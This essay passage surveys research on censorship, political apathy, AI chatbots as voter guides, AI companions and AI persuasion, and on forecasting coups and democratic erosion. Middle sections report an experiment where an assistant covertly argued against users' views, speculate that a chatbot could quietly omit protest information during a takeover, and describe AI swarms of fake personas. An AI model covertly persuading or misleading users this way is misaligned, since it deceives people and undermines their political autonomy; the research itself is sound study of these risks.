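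Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received the tools never used them, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit those sites by rewarding them for finding quiz answers there. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. In the inequality, *v* had been low because they did not know what they were missing.

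Reading uncensored news taught the students more about current events, made them more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and made them more likely to plan on leaving China, according to the American Economic Association. They passed on only a little of what they learned to other students. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people gained access to an uncensored internet.

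Indifference seems a better explanation than fear, because the researchers recorded which foreign sites all the students visited, and the encouraged students read foreign news anyway. Their new plans to emigrate are a reason for caution about what information can achieve, because a graduate who leaves has given up on her government without resisting it.

### When a block backfires

The students in Beijing had never made a habit of reading foreign news, but people behave differently when they lose something they already use every day. In September 2014, during large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people in mainland China had been using to share photographs.

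William Hobbs and Roberts tracked what these people did next in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Millions of them got virtual private networks, or VPNs, which disguise a connection to get past the block. Most wanted their photographs back and had shown little interest in politics, but a VPN also gives access to everything else the government has blocked. Many of the new users joined Twitter and Facebook, read forbidden political pages on Wikipedia, followed Chinese activists and discussed the protests in Hong Kong.

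A user who valued political news at 5 would not have bought a VPN to read it, because 5 is less than 2 + 4. Once she had a VPN for her photographs, *c* was close to zero, so she would read the news because 5 is more than 4. Love of entertainment led people to politics in this case, whereas it had kept East Germans content.

Many other Instagram users gave up, and people who read about a protest may not join one. Still, the episode shows that people who look apathetic may only lack a reason to take the first step. Censorship backfired in East Germany as well. PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* describes research that used state television's weekly surveys and found that the broadcaster's failure to report on the thousands of people leaving the country in 1989 increased public disapproval.

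### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, provides the broadest evidence against the idea that new media pacify people. They combined maps of 3G, the first widespread form of fast mobile internet, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Because 3G reached some regions before others, they could compare changes in opinion within the same country. As a further check, they used lightning frequency, since lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of mobile networks.

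On average, approval of government fell as 3G arrived. This happened only where the internet was uncensored, and the effect was stronger where governments censored the traditional press. People seem to have learned things their leaders preferred to hide. After the Panama Papers and other corruption scandals, for instance, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G.

Smartphones are at least as entertaining as Italian television was in the 1980s, and people could have used them only for games. But enough people came across political news on them to shift opinion in thousands of regions. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that convenience makes people passive, but it does not show that mobile internet protects democracy. In European elections, governing parties lost votes where 3G spread and populist parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. Distrust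 can help voters remove a corrupt leader, but it can also make them welcome one who promises to get rid of the whole system, as many Tunisians did in 2021.

### What to expect from a new medium

A new medium that entertains people better than it informs them will probably reduce attention to local politics more than to national politics, because people follow local politics less eagerly and learn about it from fewer sources. Turnout is likely to fall by only a few percentage points over a decade. In the imaginary town where a protest needs 300 people, losing 20 would matter only if barely enough people had been willing to come.

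People eventually learn to organise with a new medium, but in Italy this took more than ten years after broadband arrived. A leader who dismantled democracy in the meantime would face many citizens who had stopped voting and had not yet found another way to act.

Such a leader would do well to leave entertainment alone. The Instagram users looked for a way around the censors because they suddenly lost something they enjoyed. If Instagram had kept working while political news became a little harder to find each month, most would have had no reason to buy a VPN. The same could be true of any medium that people use mainly for things other than political news, including chatbots.

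These studies measured votes, knowledge, approval and reading habits, which are only weak evidence of how people would act during a coup. East Germany comes closest to a test of how people behave in a political crisis, and surveys there were a poor guide. In the winter of 1988–89, more than three-quarters of the young people in Kern and Hainmueller's sample agreed that they felt closely attached to East Germany. By November 1989, huge crowds were demonstrating against its government and the Berlin Wall was open.

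## Does AI make citizens less politically engaged?

Unlike television, a single chatbot can explain a ballot measure, comfort a lonely teenager, argue about taxes for a quarter of an hour and write posts in the voices of people who don't exist. AI could therefore reduce political engagement in several ways. Citizens might hand their political judgement to an assistant, or give their time and attention to AI companions and entertainment. AI might also persuade them to do nothing, or fill the internet with so many fakes that people stop believing what they see.

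Not all of these effects would produce apathy. Someone absorbed in an AI companion may lose interest in politics, but someone who relies on an AI assistant may care a great deal and know less than she thinks. People who doubt everything may be resigned, or they may be unable to tell whether anyone else would join them in acting.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a liberal Democrat named Taylor asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help her vote strategically in the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who briefly looked likely to win one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced.

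Taylor chose the goal herself and asked for links to progressive groups she could trust. But deciding how to vote to achieve that goal also took political judgement. When two candidates go through, the best way to keep a third out is to back whichever rival is in most danger of losing a place to him. If Bass was safe, a vote for Raman would have done more to stop Pratt. A voter who accepts such advice without thinking about this may not realise that she has left some of the political judgement to the AI.

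Few conversations with chatbots are like Taylor's. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues in the broadest sense made up almost 6%. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about 0.5% of conversations, about as common as home furnishing, and estimates that 3% of those political conversations end in advice.

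These percentages could be small even if many people consult chatbots about politics. If every user had 200 conversations a year and asked about an election in one of them, only 0.5% of conversations would be about elections.

People who talk to AI about politics mostly want practical help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used AI to classify 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a definition broad enough to include drafting a complaint to a government agency. Users asked for information, wrote texts and worked through documents far more often than they stated opinions. But after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans' political conversations became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, while those elsewhere did not. These changes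 show that some people who consult AI about politics still care who wins elections. The conversations come from people who agreed to share them or used public test sites, so they do not represent all users.

### What voters learn from chatbots

Several trials have tested whether chatbots help voters who want to be informed. Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians for *BallotBot* before the November 2024 election. Half received a chatbot that used the state's official voter guide to answer questions about a ballot measure, and half received a digital version of the guide. The chatbot group did 18% better on detailed questions, took 10% less time to answer them, and was about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer.

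The chatbot also seems to have made people more curious. When participants could look up an aspect of the measure that mattered to them, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer on it, and they were 73% more likely to explore other measures. But a week later, both groups scored the same on a similar quiz taken without help. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

Another AI voter guide may have increased participation more. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the same election cycle. Those who used the guide became more likely to say they intended to vote, and less hostile to the other party, than those who used their usual sources. The effect on turnout was probably smaller, because some people who intend to vote don't.

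There is similar evidence for older online questionnaires that match voters with parties. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which concluded that these tools increased turnout. People who seek out such a questionnaire may have been more likely to vote anyway, so studies that did not assign it at random could exaggerate its effect.

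Chatbots might be most useful to people who find politics bewildering. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that matched voters with parties. Participants with moderately low confidence that they could understand politics and take part in it (political self-efficacy) had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as the most confident participants. People who lack this confidence are close to resignation. However, the participants were judging their own learning, and BallotBot's users lost their advantage within a week.

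These results count against the simple idea that an AI assistant makes voters lazy. In the terms used earlier for censorship, a chatbot reduces *c*, the effort of finding political news, so more people should find the news worth that effort. But researchers built the tools in these trials to be accurate and neutral, and people used them for a few weeks at most, so the trials cannot show what happens to someone who consults a commercial chatbot for ten years.

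Heavy reliance on one assistant could also make the public as a whole more likely to miss a threat, even if each citizen became better informed. Suppose the 1,000 people in the imaginary town each judge independently whether a decree is unlawful, with a 60% chance of being right. About 600 will recognise the danger, and at least the 300 needed for a protest almost certainly will. Now suppose they all believe the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time. Each person is now more likely to be right, but there is a 10% chance that the whole town is wrong at once. This is one way the epistemic interference Hadshar describes could happen by accident. The risk shrinks if people use different assistants or check the answers with a neighbour.

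### Companions, loneliness and lost attention

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had tried an AI companion, and about half of those were regular users. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with AI, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). The surveys define companionship differently, so they cannot show which country uses AI companions most.

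Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this does not show that the AI made them lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely and 29% of the rest take up an AI companion. That gives 332 users, close to the 33% Gallup found. About 30% of the users are lonely, compared with 15% of everyone else, even though the AI has affected no one. The Gallup researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

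Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of how chatbots affect loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes one that tracked more than 2,000 people, and major events in their lives, for twelve months. The study suggests that talking to chatbots does not relieve loneliness. National trends are weaker evidence. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while more people were confiding in chatbots, but it would be rash to attribute either this fall or the loneliness in Gallup's survey to chatbots.

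Loneliness is different from political apathy. The theory of Nazism that Berman challenged held that lonely people joined the first movement that offered them somewhere to belong, so loneliness would make people easier to mobilise. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young users of AI companions have not withdrawn from other people.

The effect on political interest probably depends on what AI companions replace. Suppose a student spends 20 hours a week on her phone, including 30 minutes on news, then starts spending 5 of those hours with a companion. If the companion takes time evenly from everything else, she loses 7.5 minutes of news. If it replaces only short videos, she loses none. In Gallup's study, 72% of young people said they spent time online scrolling through short videos and similar posts, so companions could displace plenty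 of other entertainment. American television reduced political engagement partly by displacing newspapers, which few teenagers read now.

The strongest reason for concern is still the evidence from Italy that children with better reception of Berlusconi's channels grew up less interested in politics. If AI companions work in a similar way, the damage would not appear in surveys of today's users for another ten or twenty years, and it might never appear in turnout.

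### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

AI could also reduce engagement by persuading people that action is pointless or wrong. It is good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which a human or an AI argued for it. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much more their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

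| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary online workers** | 4.7 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 |
| **Top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 |
| **Elite debaters, including four world champions** | 8.3 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching against the AI** | 9.7 |
| **AI** | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from its speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

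In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

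AI can also be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. AEI describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in earlier presidential campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

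### Eight weeks of hints

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to talk about whatever the researchers chose. To see what happens when users choose the topic, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a working assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

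The covert campaign changed the equivalent of 1 vote in 100 on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, while the single open conversation changed 21 in 100. The covert campaign's result could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 votes in 100. A more sensitive measure based on three questions did show a small effect from the covert campaign, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

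This is partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Only 60% of the group ever had a conversation in which it did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But people whose earlier conversations had offered the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also noticed the remarks, and were more likely to consider the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

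Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and might drive customers away. They tested persuasion on a subject few people feel strongly about, which should have made it easier. But they deliberately restrained the assistant and changed only its instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

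The lack of openings for a chatbot to bring up politics may protect people less during a takeover. If soldiers surrounded parliament, millions of people might ask a chatbot what was happening, and the conversation would be about politics from the start. A subtle chatbot would hardly need to argue, because it could give a dull account of emergency powers and leave out where people were gathering. This would resemble the friction that Roberts describes in Chinese censorship more than persuasion, and users would have no slanted argument to notice.

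### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A voter who switches from favouring basic income to opposing it is as likely to vote as before. In Graham and Svolik's formula, this kind of persuasion changes the policy she wants, *x*, whereas apathy reduces how much she cares about policy, *a*, and democracy, *d*. The 21 points in the basic income experiment therefore measure how many people changed sides and do not show how many lost interest.

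Changing what people do also seems to take different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

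The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI meant to keep a crowd at home would likewise not need to change anyone's mind about the government. It could focus on sympathisers who had not yet decided whether to go.

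These petition trials tested appeals to act, and an appeal to do nothing might work better or worse. Staying at home takes no effort, so it should be easier to recommend. But a campaign for inaction can't reduce turnout among people who would have stayed at home anyway, and people who have already decided to march are probably the hardest to dissuade.

One experiment suggests how AI could discourage political action. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI about housing, immigration and the economy made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. When the AI tried to strengthen people's beliefs, it had no detectable effect. People who are less sure of their beliefs may be less willing to risk arrest for them. But certainty also leads partisans to forgive their own side, so doubt might make some of them more willing to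 punish their own leaders for breaking the rules.

### Doubting what is real

People do not yet seem suspicious enough of AI. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones might believe too much, or eventually believe nothing.

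Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fabricated recording circulated in which a liberal candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) says he thinks it may have swayed a very close contest, though that is hard to establish. He sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum and Chile's September 2022 constitutional vote, but both came before ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence about today's chatbots.

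Doubt about whether accounts are real could stop a protest even if none of them are fake. Suppose 500 accounts in a town announce that they will be in the square tonight, and all of them belong to real residents. One woman will go only if she expects at least 300 others. If she thinks a third of the accounts are fake, she expects about 333 people and goes, but if she thinks half are fake, she expects 250 and stays at home. If everyone has the same threshold and thinks half the accounts are fake, nobody goes, even though nobody has lost interest in politics.

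Fake accounts run by AI would make it harder for an opponent of a regime to guess how many people share her view. Altman imagines a large number of AI personas, posing as worried mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed factory workers, that debate in local dialects across thousands of online forums until their opinion seems to be everybody's. Researchers call a coordinated group of such accounts an AI swarm. Older automated accounts mostly repeated a message, but those in a swarm can hold a conversation, remember it and adapt. After a coup, a swarm could pose as a contented public and convince each opponent that she was alone.

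Leaders could be deceived as well. In Bermeo's cases, politicians mistook a noisy minority for the nation, and a swarm of AI-run accounts could fake such a minority. Physical crowds are harder to fake because people can go and look. So if citizens stopped trusting what they read online, organising resistance would depend more on unions, churches and neighbours who know one another in person.

### Cheaper participation, weaker organisations

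AI also makes it easier to take part in politics. It can help people translate an official letter, object to a planning decision or understand a court ruling, which many would otherwise not do. The petition experiments show that it can get sympathetic people to act. It can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own open conversation had. Small groups with little money might use the same abilities to organise and compete with richer opponents.

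Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, worries about how this would affect direct democracy. In some countries, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on a law. He has argued that such votes can be a safety valve because they give people a lawful way to overrule politicians. AI would make these votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, finding supporters and tailoring a message to each voter. In his view, AI would also erode public debate, weaken civil society and spread distrust.

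He illustrates the danger with a scenario set in an invented European country in 2029. An AI system with secret backers drafts a law to carry out mass deportations of undocumented migrants and stop nearly all asylum claims. It finds sympathetic voters and directs volunteers to collect their signatures, which takes days instead of the years activists once needed. Fake personas and a forged recording help the law pass with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis follows.

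This scenario is not evidence that anything similar will happen, but it shows a real drawback of making participation easy. A campaign that needed 2,000 volunteers to collect signatures used to create a network of people who knew one another and had practised working together. Aslan and Özkan found that such organisation mattered more for resisting coups than a general desire for change. If software does the volunteers' work, the country still gets its vote, but the network doesn't form.

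People could not detect this danger from low turnout, because they would be signing and voting more than ever. The danger is closer to Huntington's fear that participation would outgrow the institutions that channel it. Altman hopes that AI can support deliberation instead. The BallotBot trial is somewhat encouraging, since people with the chatbot chose to spend longer learning about the ballot measures.

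### Consent and convenience

People can also give up influence without an election or coup. In *The Tech Coup* (2024), Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, argues that technology companies have taken over decisions and functions that belong to democratic governments. She says this has happened largely with the public's consent, as governments buy the companies' services and citizens use their products. This is not a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition, because nobody tries to unseat the sitting executive.

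People who ask a chatbot about the candidates may not be apathetic. Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate* cites the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 idea of rational ignorance. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, so it makes little sense to study the choices for hours. Suppose the better candidate would be worth £10,000 to a voter, and she has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Studying the candidates is then worth at most a tenth of a penny to her. Asking a chatbot for two minutes is a sensible compromise, and it may leave her better informed than she would otherwise be.

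Downs's reasoning also implies that citizens should not bother to vote, yet most do, so it cannot fully explain how they think. And a choice that is reasonable for each person can still be bad for everyone. For example, an unlawful decree will go unnoticed if every citizen relies on someone else to notice it.

People who have weighed up a service and chosen it for convenience will object or leave if it begins to work against them, while people who never cared will not. Users in the basic income experiment behaved like the first group, since even slight bias made them less willing to stay. Many young Britons also use AI companions without being devoted to them, since only one in four told Autonomy that they trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit".

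Consent to an AI system means less when people cannot opt out of it. A voter who distrusts her chatbot can switch to another, but a benefit claimant cannot choose which company screens her application, and a driver cannot avoid the number-plate readers on his street. Many of these claimants and drivers never knew that a public body had made the choice for them. Their silence could be approval, ignorance or resignation, so the company and the government would be wrong to treat it as permission.

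## Warning signs and how well they forecast

Public silence does not reliably show whether people could still stop a takeover. A better warning sign would show which step of resistance was failing: noticing the takeover, judging it illegitimate, expecting others to act, acting, or imposing consequences on the ruler. Researchers already collect data relevant to each step, though mostly for other purposes.

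### A measure for each step

Falling attention to news is the easiest warning sign to track. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in dozens of countries every year how interested they are in the news and how often they avoid it. If interest falls for several years, fewer people are likely to notice a takeover early. But the figures don't distinguish indifferent citizens from resigned ones, who may avoid the news because it upsets them.

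Several organisations record the abuses that people would have to judge. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on 173 countries, in which analysts rate each event's effect on democracy on a five-point scale. The Democratic Erosion Consortium (2025) has gathered 22,507 observations covering 2000 to 2023 from student case studies and Freedom House reports. These records don't measure whether citizens minded the abuses. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, comes closer to measuring this by regularly asking experts and the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. If abuses increase while the public's ratings hold steady, people are probably missing or excusing them. Even a low rating is weak evidence of what people would do, since Graham and Svolik's respondents mostly recognised undemocratic practices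 but rarely switched parties over them.

AI could affect this judgement too. *Democracy and AI*, a review by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 47% of people in the project's global surveys said talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs. The experiment on housing, immigration and the economy found the opposite. People may be bad at noticing how chatbots change them, or they may mostly discuss other subjects with chatbots.

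Expectations about others are harder to measure. The World Values Survey asks people whether they have joined a peaceful demonstration, might join one or never would, but not what they expect others to do. Pollsters could also ask people how many of their neighbours would go. If 700 people in the town of 1,000 were willing to march with 300 others, but most of them expected only 200 to turn up, the march would not happen. The gap between 700 and 200 would be the warning sign. It could close overnight if a popular leader called on people to march, so even a good survey would go out of date quickly.

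V-Dem has the broadest data on participation. Its ratings, reported by Nord and colleagues, come from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts and cover over 600 attributes of democracy, including how freely civic groups operate and how many people are active in them. The ratings don't show what people are mobilising for or who will benefit. In Madagascar in 2025, youth-led protests forced a change of government, but soldiers took power. An analyst who treated rising participation as a sign of safety would have been reassured just before the coup. The United Nations' development agency (UNDP 2026) examines this case alongside the coups and attempted coups in Guinea-Bissau and Benin that year.

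The OECD's yearly figures on how much revenue governments get from wages, companies and other sources offer one indicator of the public's leverage. A shift from wages to corporate profits would suggest that strikes were becoming less costly to the state. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) gives a reason to watch this closely. He considers large-scale automation of work, and the inequality it could bring, the greatest threat that automation poses to democracies, and sees automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing factors. But tax figures would not show whether a government still needed many people to enforce its orders, because it could rely on income tax for years after automating its riot police.

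### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an analyst combined some of these measures into a single alarm. In a group of countries where takeovers succeed in 2% of years, the alarm goes off before 80% of them, and also goes off in 10% of the years in which nothing happens. That sounds fairly accurate. Over 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | Takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 16 | 98 |
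| **No alarm** | 4 | 882 |

When the alarm goes off, the chance of a takeover is

16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%.

After an alarm, the risk is seven times its usual level, but about six in seven alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because the risk then falls below 0.5 percent.

If a second alarm of the same quality also went off, the risk would rise to 57%, provided that the two alarms' errors were independent. Errors in measures of public engagement are unlikely to be independent. Interest in news, party membership and turnout might all fall during an uneventful decade of competent government, producing three false alarms with the same cause.

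She could also make the alarm stricter. If it gave false alarms in 2% of quiet years but missed ten of the twenty takeovers instead of four, an alarm would mean a 34% risk of a takeover.

### Forecasting a fall in the rankings

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a system that estimates the chance that a country will become more authoritarian within two years. A country counts as more authoritarian if it drops at least one of V-Dem's four categories, which run from liberal democracy through electoral democracy and electoral autocracy to closed autocracy. The system averages three machine-learning models that use more than 400 variables from earlier years, such as income, past coups, armed conflict and V-Dem's own ratings. The average chance of a drop is about 4%.

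To test the system fairly, the researchers trained it only on data available at the time, then compared its forecasts with what happened. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports a score of 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy for 2010 to 2019. This means that, given one random country that dropped and one that did not, there was an 85% chance that the system had rated the first as riskier. Guessing would score 0.50.

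The imaginary alarm would also score 0.85, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a good real system. At V-Dem's average risk of 4% rather than 2%, an alarm of that quality would mean a 25% chance of a drop. V-Dem's second score measures roughly what share of alarms are correct, averaged over strict and loose settings. The system got 0.45, far better than the 0.04 expected from guessing, but that also implies many false alarms.

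These forecasts cover more than the end of democracies, because an electoral autocracy that stops holding real elections also counts as a drop. They can miss serious damage that leaves a country in the same category. The latest forecasts on the site are for 2022 and 2023.

### Reading the newspapers

A court can lose its independence in a few weeks, faster than yearly ratings can show. *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text for Detecting and Predicting Disruptive Institutional Events* (Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues, 2026) uses headlines from more than 170 countries to track military coups, irregular extensions of term limits and the weakening of courts. Software converts each headline into numbers that represent its meaning and compares it with example headlines about each kind of event. A headline about a president "reorganising" the constitutional court can therefore count as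 a sign of weakening courts even if it never mentions an attack on judges. The researchers combined the results by country and month, checked some of them by hand, and used them to forecast events over the following twelve months.

Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* trained its detection system on news from 1989 to 2014 and tested it on later news, up to October 2025. The paper reports that the system detected events more accurately than keyword searches did, especially attacks on courts and changes to term limits, which journalists describe in many different ways. It also reports that the forecasts distinguished high-risk from low-risk months "relatively well".

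The method depends on newspapers reporting such events. A government that takes over the press before it moves against the courts could make the country look calmer as the danger grows. Foreign coverage would help, but it tends to start after events have become dramatic.

### Why soldiers predict coups better than prices do

Four master's students at the London School of Economics studied coup risk in 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* reports that the strongest predictor was military influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the past five years was associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors by themselves. The result for military influence fits Finer's view that armies that already blackmail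 ministers are well on the way to replacing them.

Stronger judicial checks on the government were associated with a higher risk of coups. The students suggest this is because rulers in some countries use the courts against their opponents. Judicial checks can help predict coups without causing them, and a government would be foolish to weaken its courts in the hope of preventing one.

One of the students' models compares each country with its closest historical matches. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten closest matches later had coups, and Burkina Faso had two that year. Haiti in 2024 was harder to predict, with a predicted probability of about 0.3. The students call that relatively low, but it is far above the average rate, since coup attempts occur in only about 4 of every 100 country-years. Their scores are therefore probably better for ranking countries than as literal probabilities.

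Haiti's score was nevertheless 1.57 standard deviations above its own average, and what the students count as a coup followed within weeks. They treat this as a success for comparing each country with its own past. But if risk scores followed a bell curve, about 6% would be that high by chance, or roughly nine of the 150 countries every year. Haiti's case doesn't show how many of the other high scores would have been false alarms.

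LSE also reports that the models missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later. The students think models built on structural conditions cannot detect a crisis that grows out of political rhetoric.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm a missed coup does. Vassallo and colleagues found that income per head was roughly 10% to 14% lower within a decade of a coup. At a 14% risk, the expected loss is between 1% and 2% of income per head, not counting lost lives and freedoms. Extra election observers or a review of army promotions would be cheap by comparison, but a state of emergency would not. A leader planning a self-coup might also welcome an official warning as an excuse to declare one.

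### Does civic engagement improve the forecasts?

None of these three projects answers this question. V-Dem's 400 variables include ratings of civic life, but V-Dem cautions that its models are too complex to show which variables drive a forecast. Its other forecasting tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, predicts sharp changes in six areas, including the freedom of associations, so it treats the loss of civic life as an outcome to forecast. The Barcelona system monitors the actions of leaders and soldiers. The LSE students list protest among the signals that such models have only recently begun to include.

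A proper test would run the same model with and without measures of public engagement and compare its accuracy on years not used to fit it. It should also treat coups and erosion separately, because protest near the capital once tended to precede coups, while strong opposition movements have helped to reverse erosion. In a single model, these effects could cancel out and make the public appear not to matter. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* has monthly forecasts for four types of breakdown, which would suit this test well.

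There is better evidence for a warning sign among elites. The political scientist Angiolillo measured how far parties in 178 countries supported or opposed democracy between 1970 and 2019. According to PoliSciData's summary of his results, shifts in the parties' positions often came before regime changes, both toward and away from democracy. This fits Bartels's emphasis on leaders over the public mood, though leaders may have been responding to what they expected voters to tolerate.

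### Scoring 27 countries on AI

A pilot index covering 27 countries measures how exposed each is to democratic erosion that AI would make worse. It averages scores for economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarisation. Higher scores mean less exposure. Denmark scores highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6, and the top ten are all liberal democracies.

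That ranking partly reflects how the team built the index. Only 29 of its 117 indicators concern AI, while the other 88 measure the general health of democracy. The team included the 88 partly so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same level of AI. They did this after talking with Jeba Sania, who thought less advanced AI would be dangerous in a state where power was already concentrated. Her view is plausible, but her own comparison of six AI systems found many of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies.

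The choice of average is also a judgement. Suppose country A scores 80 in four areas and 20 in the fifth, while country B scores 65 in all five. A simple average puts A ahead by 68 to 65. A geometric average, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, puts B ahead by 65 to 61 because one very low score lowers it more. The team used the simple average and acknowledged that the choice matters. New Zealand ranks tenth by their method and nineteenth by the geometric average. If the steps of public resistance combine by multiplication, as in the formula for stopping a takeover, the geometric average better reflects how resistance fails.

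The index also leaves out any indicator for which a country has no figures, so a country's score would rise if its government stopped publishing its one bad result. The five areas count equally in the average, but countries differ only about half as much on polarisation as on the others, so polarisation affects the rankings less.

Public apathy is not one of the index's five areas. The index also does not yet cover the use of AI inside the executive branch, although AI that obeys only the head of government is among the dangers Davidson and colleagues fear most. The team recognises this gap. The index is a reasoned list of vulnerabilities, and nobody can check it against a real case because no AI-enabled takeover has occurred.

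### Gloomy experts and slow markets

People can think about events that have never happened, so forecasters might succeed where models lack data. Their record on American democracy is mixed. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* checked the predictions of experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch about 69 bad events, such as deadly violence over an election result. On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, and 22% happened.

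The experts forecast much better as a group than individually. Of 40 events that the median expert thought less than 50% likely, only one happened, while 13 of the 16 rated above 75% did. After Little corrected the median forecast for past pessimism, its average squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.20 for individual experts and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who rules on its procedures, by June 2025. The correction lowered that to 14%, and she kept her job. Little fitted the correction to the same 69 events, so it may work less well on new ones.

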